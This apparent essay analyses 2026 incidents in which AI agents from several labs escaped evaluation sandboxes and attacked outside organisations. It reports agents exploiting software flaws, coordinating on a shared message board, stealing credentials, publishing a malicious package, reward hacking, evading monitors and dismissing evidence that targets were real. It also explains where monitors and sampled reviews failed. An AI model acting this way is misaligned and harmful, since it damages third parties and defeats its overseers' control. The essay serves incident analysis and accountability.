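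As a repair to a compromised server, this was fast and fairly thorough. However, OpenAI concedes that the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The June 27 responders had already identified the board, but eight days later those leaders still did not know this or did not understand what it meant.

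It could have changed the decision to restart. Staff can respond to a single agent breaking into a server by fixing the server, but when many agents share what they learn, staff also need to ask whether the next group will find another way through. Agents were online again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8. They set up a new message board later that day, and one of them got past the network controls on July 9 by using other weaknesses in Artifactory.

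The flaws in Artifactory give the task-difficulty explanation some support, because nobody could have patched a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had discovered. But OpenAI could reduce the danger without knowing about each flaw. On July 20 it cut off the research sandboxes' outbound network access and blocked their use of Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It could have done the same on July 6. That would have disrupted a lot of research to prevent a danger that the responders believed they had dealt with, so the choice not to do it is understandable, but the obstacle was the disruption, not a lack of technical knowledge.

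In July OpenAI also described related behaviour in an internal trial of a model it had built to work on its own for long periods. The model had tried to get around restrictions, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved its monitoring and then restored access. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught many more of the model's misaligned actions when staff replayed earlier cases. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the training, arguing that a model that has learned never to give up may treat the limits of its sandbox as one more obstacle.

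This trial counts against the idea that OpenAI's leaders would never pause anything. It also shows that they had a useful method, monitoring the model's *chain of thought* (the text it writes while reasoning through a task), but had not applied it widely enough. OpenAI had mostly used it on models that its staff used for coding, and much less on research and testing. It now says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI designed that system after learning what to look for, so the claim is easier to make now than it would have been in June. Even so, it suggests that a more careful firm could have caught these agents with techniques that already existed.

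### July 16 to 20: learning from the victim

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with the agents.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack while responding to a different emergency. On July 19, agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents gained control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and that one of OpenAI's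 internal addresses had appeared in its investigation.

Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. From July 8 to July 19, OpenAI did not notice that its computers were exchanging data with a stranger's. Better monitoring could have shortened the attack or prevented the worst of it.

OpenAI behaved better once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on July 20, made the incident public on July 21, and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the research model. These steps are weak evidence that management cared about more than OpenAI's reputation, because Hugging Face already had records that pointed to OpenAI and would probably have identified it before long.

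### How much was the task to blame?

The best evidence for the task-difficulty explanation comes from training. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. The automatic scorer rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems rose in at least one run that produced the main model.

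No one at OpenAI meant to teach its models to cheat. Training involves so many tasks that staff struggle to make sure each can be solved as intended, and OpenAI says all current frontier language models engage in reward hacking. A careful firm using the same methods would therefore probably train some cheating into its models too.

But a model's tendency to cheat does not explain by itself how the cheating reached another company. That also took a shared software service, weak monitoring and several decisions to carry on. OpenAI made other choices that raised the risk:

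- It trained the main research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.
- It let agents work on some tasks for far longer than its public products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.
- It used ExploitGym although the people who built it had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI investigated this claim after the attack.

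After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been. Telling a model which systems are off limits need not stop it from attacking the permitted ones, so OpenAI could probably have taken this simple precaution and still measured hacking skill. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clear those limits were.

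OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had chosen the tasks and trained the models to be persistent. Agents had also shown much of the same behaviour on unrelated tasks in May, so by July the combination was not entirely unexpected.

### The case against OpenAI's leaders

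The most damaging evidence about OpenAI's leadership appeared in the New York Times on September 29. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

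The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus sees the story as proof of the leadership explanation. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) summarises the affair as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos", calls for the board to replace the management, and compares the case with the Ford Pinto.

These warnings call for some caution, because employees at any large company warn about many things, and after an accident reporters look for the warnings that came true. Less caution is needed here, because the employees named the weakness that OpenAI later admitted to, and the reporters saw the messages themselves instead of relying on people's memories. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety and took such concerns seriously. He did not address the emails directly in the comments that the Times printed, though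 he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone so far to demonstrate the problem. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, had resigned and described its safety culture as broken.

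None of this establishes that the executives expected an attack and chose to accept it, as the amoral calculator would have done. Their reply to the employees fits carelessness and shared pressure equally well, because a manager who refuses a precaution to meet a release date may be reckless, under pressure from competitors, or both. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* blames the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, above anyone else, but it also suggests that OpenAI took greater risks because it had fallen behind Anthropic.

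Pressure to meet a release date cannot explain everything, either. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, but the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for the public. OpenAI could have stopped testing that model without missing a launch. The race may still have mattered, since research on one model feeds into the next, but the link is less direct than it appears from the emails alone.

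To separate the effects of leadership from those of pressure, we would need to know how executives at other firms responded to similar warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research non-profit, told the Times that OpenAI's very bad security and sloppy training made the problem in some sense specific to the company, but that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement.

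Employees told the Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, dismissing Altman might satisfy the public without changing who responds to the next warning. It could still help if his successor gave the security team more power to delay a test, but that power would matter more than the change of leader.

### The fixes, and the repeat on September 20

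OpenAI's action plan had four parts: stronger isolation of research systems, more monitoring of chains of thought, changes to training, and a clearer process for responding to incidents. Some of the plan was specific enough for outsiders to compare with later events. For example, OpenAI wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

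In August, OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In July, outside experts had told Fortune that the attack may have put the models in a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a pause (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

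On September 20 an incident tested the new controls. During a training run, an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches did not help, it found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

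According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether it should stop at all. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

| | July | September 20 |
|---|---|---|
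| From internet access to the alert that led to a shutdown | About 11½ days | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping the run | About 5½ hours | About 2½ hours |

The comparison is rough because the events differ in size and the July alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. It still shows that the repairs improved detection, which was about a thousand times faster, much more than stopping the activity, which was only about twice as fast. If the September alert counted among the most severe, the staff also missed their own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

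The slow response is the clearest organisational failure in the sequence. In June, responders could say they had no rule for this kind of behaviour. By September OpenAI had announced such a rule, the alert had arrived in time and a person had read it. OpenAI could have made the automatic stop work, and told staff what to do if it failed, without a scientific breakthrough. Regular drills with a fake breach might have exposed both problems beforehand.

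The agent's behaviour is better evidence of difficulty. OpenAI says that the training score already penalised what the agent did, and the agent did it anyway. OpenAI had rewarded cheating by mistake in the earlier runs, but such a mistake does not fully explain the problem in September. A penalty can take many attempts to change a model's behaviour, and until it does, the developer depends on its sandbox and staff.

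The damage was small, because the agent only exchanged questions and answers with a chatbot. OpenAI nonetheless paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. It added blocking controls at two independent layers and decided not to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, presents the incident as proof that the first upgrades were insufficient. The network controls and the stopping procedure were insufficient, but the faster alert was an improvement.

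The Times adds that a review of past activity found other cases of unauthorised internet access that no one had noticed at the time. The quick detection on September 20 may therefore have been better than usual for OpenAI. On September 28, OpenAI announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

OpenAI withheld a finished model, which is expensive and hard to reconcile with the claim that its leaders will always put the release date first. But they made that decision under intense public scrutiny, whereas the executives who answered the two employees did so in private. The same people may decide differently once public attention fades.

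### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the team in May did not get the leak closed, what the on-call staff believed on June 27, or who could have overruled them. Those answers would best distinguish between the three explanations. The company limited the report to technical lessons and said that it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. It conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

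METR and Redwood could not fill that gap. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they concentrated on the last week. The events in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own servers on July 19 and the company's handling of the incident were out of scope. *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* objects especially to the exclusion of the server takeover, which its author considers the most worrying event.

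OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what METR published. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting investigators in future. It says that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but that it stands by its findings. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably.

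Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni, who says he never shared the company's intellectual property, fears that OpenAI will use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

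The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The dismissals could still make the decisions of May and June harder to explain. The three also say that their former colleagues, some of whom may know what happened, have become more afraid to speak.

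## Anthropic and the breaches during its evaluations

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and many people in the field credit it with a stronger safety culture than its competitors. Its models had nonetheless begun breaking into other organisations' systems months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. This is evidence against the explanation that careless leaders are the main cause of such incidents, because Anthropic should then have been one of the firms least likely to have one.

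On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

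### What the models did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret text. A contractor called Irregular built the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

A fourth incident, from January, came to light in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9.

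| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied user data | It lost access to the company's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out |
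| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

For Opus 4.7, the last column describes the run that Anthropic studied most closely. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and according to Anthropic, no one stepped in to end any of them.

There was ample time to notice the problem in the Mythos 5 run. The model took about 1,400 actions before it published its package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, so it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and looked for money to pay for one. Early on, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then decided that it was in a simulation. PyPI's own security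 systems removed the package within an hour.

### Why the internet was open

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. It has not published what each company thought the other had agreed to do, so outsiders cannot tell whether somebody misread an instruction or nobody wrote one. Neither company checked the result thoroughly enough to find the open connection. Testing whether a machine can load a public web page is easy, so task difficulty does little to explain this part of the failure.

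A single misunderstanding could lead to the breaches because Anthropic had few other safeguards in place. Its August 31 follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic could also have verified that the sandbox was sealed, monitored the runs as they happened and listed the permitted targets in the instructions. The instructions it did give may have made matters worse, because they set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and the false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

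Better instructions would have helped, though not reliably. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Relying on instructions alone would therefore still have been a problem during a run of many hours.

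Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and only six of the 141,006 runs contained a breach. If a firm reviewed a random 1 per cent of those runs and recognised every breach it saw, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even a 10 per cent sample would miss all six more often than not. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample, but the calculation shows how a firm can review its tests regularly and still miss every breach.

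Once Anthropic searched specifically for internet access, it found the three incidents in about a day. This suggests that it could have found the April breaches much earlier without new science. The search was also hasty. It missed a group of transcripts, including those of the January incident, that Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR, the research organisation that had also studied OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar or greater severity.

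The January incident also makes it harder to put most of the blame on the contractor. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own testing software. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it looked for other machines.

### How the failure differed from OpenAI's

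OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to get online, which Anthropic's models did not have to do. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the work continue, whereas no public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic saw a comparable warning. But OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, with help from the victim's announcement, while Anthropic took about three months to discover the April breaches and about seven months to discover the January one.

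In July, Anthropic made its own, more flattering comparison. It said that it had found its incidents through a proactive review, that its models had used an open path, and that its most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend.

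The first two points still stand, although OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which was proactive only in the sense that no victim had complained. The other two looked much weaker by September. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had backed off, the model backed off again only about 5 per cent of the time, so the company now says that the original decision may have been lucky. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation of why the models attacked, which had relied on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Further tests suggested that they had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at individual results from the run without the surrounding context and judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgement in about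 1 per cent of its actions.

The July list resembles what Cook and Woods called distancing through differencing, but Anthropic behaved better than the manufacturer whose staff dismissed news of another plant's fire. After hearing about OpenAI's incident, Anthropic began searching its own records within two days. It looked for reassuring differences only after it found breaches of its own, and it publicly corrected its main claim six weeks later.

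The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) responded to the July report by calling the incidents "something of a pattern". Although the two disclosures were linked, Anthropic's incidents began first and involved a different weakness, so they are separate evidence that incidents at different developers have a common cause. One plausible cause is that firms run thousands of hacking tests, switch off safeguards to measure what the models can do, and monitor only part of what happens. At both firms, models also turned to outside systems after failing to complete a task.

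### Training environments grew faster than the checks

The models got online through an open connection, and Anthropic suspects they attacked what they found there partly because of training environments that reward cheating or are impossible to solve without it. The company had been trying to remove these environments for months before the breaches became known.

In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks could flag suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one, and problems arose faster than staff could handle them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain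 of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models. The freeze lasted about a month, during which staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors, and put them back into use only after fixing them.

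At about the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If these accounts are accurate, it is hard to argue that the company's leaders put speed ahead of everything else. But Anthropic says the security effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. In the same month that the company was spending heavily on safety, at least one of its models was inside another company's systems.

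The new checks on training also depended on people to interpret alarms. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed environments that the automated monitors had correctly flagged, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic does not say how often this happened or why. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise, which suggests that false alarms were a problem. Even careful reviewers could easily dismiss a correct flag if they had a long queue of alarms and many were false. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on June 27, when staff recognised unusual activity and advised that the run could continue.

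One decision about Mythos 5 looks more like a trade-off between safety and the product. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without a few early environments designed to teach it appropriate limits. One kind of environment set an impossible task and rewarded the model only if it accepted that it couldn't be done and stopped. Staff had weak evidence that these environments made the model lazy, and little evidence that they did any good. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

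Anthropic now calls the removal of these environments a mistake caused by imperfect information. It thinks the choice probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with its newer models. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

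Nobody seems to have expected the decision to cause harm, so the leaders in this episode do not look like amoral calculators. But the episode does show ordinary commercial pressure. The benefit to users was easy to see and the danger could not be distinguished from noise, so the safety measure had to be shown to be worthwhile before it could be kept.

### The experiment with 80 flawed environments

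To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it had identified as open to cheating. In some, monitoring had caught models cheating during actual training runs, and in others, reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The researchers then placed the model in simulated situations, some of which drew on the summer's incidents. A second AI model generated the computer systems' responses, so no real system was at risk.

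The trained model pursued high scores aggressively. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and other companies, tampered with the scoring of its work, and tried to evade monitoring. It would also give advice about biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Neither the same model before this extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the cyber simulations.

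Anthropic reported figures for one of these tests, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26 to 52 per cent. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did so.

The comparison of the model before and after its extra training is especially informative because the firm, its leaders and its stated values stayed the same, while the training environments and the model's behaviour changed. Poor training environments can therefore cause dangerous behaviour whatever the leaders' motives. A well-meaning firm whose reviewers fall behind could end up with a more dangerous model than a greedy firm that vets its environments well. Leaders still matter, because they decide how many people vet the environments and whether those people can stop a training run.

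There are several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so flawed environments made up a far larger share of the model's training than they ordinarily would. The production models had also had other training that might account for part of the gap between them and the model trained to cheat. A score of zero in one scenario is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. Mythos 5 scored zero in this simulation although it had already committed the most worrying of the real breaches, and in another simulation, modelled more closely on Anthropic's own incidents, it took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs.

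Anthropic does not claim that flawed environments fully explain the breaches. It looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. Mild forms appeared during training but did not become more common, which suggests that the scoring did not consistently reward them. The difficulty of the task is a better explanation here than it is for the open internet connection. Anthropic can list several practices that seem to help, but it cannot yet say which combination would have been enough.

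### Would Anthropic have noticed on its own?

US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 with questions about the breaches and found its August 24 reply insufficient. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) pointed out that the review had begun only after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

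Casar's "ever" is difficult to prove, but the record mostly supports him. Anthropic's routine reviews had missed the April breaches for three months. Casar had also asked whether the company could now confirm that there were only three incidents, and a week after his second letter it disclosed a fourth.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July 30 incidents, because they took place in a contractor's environment where somebody had left the internet connection open. This is reasonable if "internal security" means the defences around Anthropic's own network, which the models never had to get through. It does not answer Casar's criticism, which is about whether Anthropic was watching its models. Anthropic is more candid on that point in the same post, where it calls the incidents a failure of operational security and admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations.

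Anthropic has since built monitors that can block an action and end a run, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It designed them with the incidents in mind, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test. Anthropic also applied an older monitoring method, which reviews transcripts afterwards, to the Mythos 5 run. That monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI's own repairs may have the same weakness, because chains of thought are central to them.

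Anthropic was also slow to detect an incident outside Irregular's environments. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less severe episodes in which models exploited a software flaw, submitted forms on real websites or worked around limits on access to data. In one, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police received it on July 18, and their system marked it as spam. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

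Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual network traffic before July 23, which is his most important question for judging the organisation. He also asked whether either company kept network logs and whose job it was to read them. If someone saw the traffic and failed to get a response, the case would look much more like OpenAI's. If nobody had the job of looking, the fault would lie in how the two companies divided the work. Anthropic's three reports on the breaches do not settle this.

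### The pledge to pause

In February 2026, five months before the July disclosure, Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable, and earlier versions contained a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

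Here the company comes close to applying the shared-pressure explanation to itself. The argument may be correct, but every developer can use it, and it permits what a business would want to do anyway. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, a revision that loosens a rule in response to competitors is a sign of drift.

There is no evidence that the revision caused the breaches. One of them happened in January, before the revision, and a pledge about pausing development would not have required anyone to check an internet connection. The revision also did not stop Anthropic from pausing particular activities. It froze its training environments in April, and after the breaches it suspended its external cyber evaluations and kept its riskier training environments out of use for several weeks. But Anthropic made each of these decisions at its own discretion, and outsiders could not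 have held it to any of them in advance.

Anthropic says it would support a verifiable arrangement for the whole industry to slow down together, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace in September. But a METR study described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Amodei may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still run a company that accelerates, as the shared-pressure explanation would predict.

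### What outsiders have been able to confirm

By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four breaches. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. As of early November, METR had published no findings from this investigation.

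METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's reporting on its own risks, but neither examines how the internet connection came to be open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

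For now, Anthropic is the main source for the account of the breaches, including the misunderstanding with Irregular, the total of four incidents, the April freeze and the results of the 80-environment experiment. Some of what the company has published reflects badly on it, such as the fourth incident and the decision about Mythos 5, which makes its reports more credible but not necessarily complete. Anthropic has also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can check its interpretation of the most serious case.

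METR's access may improve. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. The public may still not learn what they find. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted much of METR's study of its research speed and that this made the work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That defence would be much weaker if Anthropic withheld the network logs of a test that ended months ago, or the name of the team that was supposed to read them.

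## Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments in which Anthropic's models got online, also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about its breaches on July 27, 2026. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it then reviewed its logs and found that other customers' models had also attacked real systems. OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned of these cases from Irregular. OpenAI's announcement in July had prompted Anthropic's search. Without that announcement, all these breaches might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

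### Meta's breach

OpenAI announced its case on August 4. The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems and altered them. Meta confirmed a breach later that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access, and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta's statement gave no date for the test, so outsiders could not tell how long the breach had gone unnoticed. Irregular says it notified every affected developer in late July. Meta therefore took about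 a week to confirm the breach, and may have done so only because a reporter had found out.

### Google's silence

Google's incidents happened in May, but Google did not confirm them until September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes three break-ins during an exercise in which the Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two it found login details in a public repository and used them.

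According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had not publicised the breaches because the model did no damage. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and sets rules about what they may touch. None of these three businesses had invited Gemini, and Google could not warn them until Irregular told it about the break-ins, about two months or more after they happened. Google did inform the three businesses and the federal authorities.

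Google also said that Gemini stopped each time it realised that it had entered a real company's systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google therefore did not regard the incidents as misalignment. Although stopping was better than continuing, Gemini had already broken in by then. Anthropic was similarly reassured when a model stopped, until replays suggested that this may have been luck, so Google's claim would need to be tested with replays too.

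After learning of their breaches, Anthropic took six days to tell the public, Meta about a week and Google about seven weeks. Much the same fault lay behind all three announcements, so the differences in timing probably reflect management decisions more than the difficulty of the work. This lends some support to a modest version of the leadership explanation, in which leaders affect how a firm behaves after an incident even if they would not have prevented it.

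### One fault at several firms

Before a developer releases a model, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulated attacks on it and on at least one other model for comparison. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this. In the scenario that led to most of the publicity, a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database.

Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether a real business used it, but missed a little-known website. The model's instructions gave the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs the model attacked the simulation, but in a handful it attacked the real website, which had weak security. In some of those runs it reached a database of real data. Irregular says models from several customers were involved, so models from more than one developer seem to have attacked the same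 company.

Irregular argues that the later disclosures "are not materially separate incidents" from Anthropic's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) also treats the breaches by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models as a single case. The entry predates Google's confirmation. Counting them together makes sense for anyone estimating how common open connections are across the industry, because the cases share a contractor.

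But Irregular goes too far when it traces everything to a single scenario. Anthropic says its three July disclosures came from three different scenarios, and the clash of names explains only one of them. It does not explain, for example, why Mythos 5 published its malicious software package. All these cases share the same fault, which is that the models had internet access.

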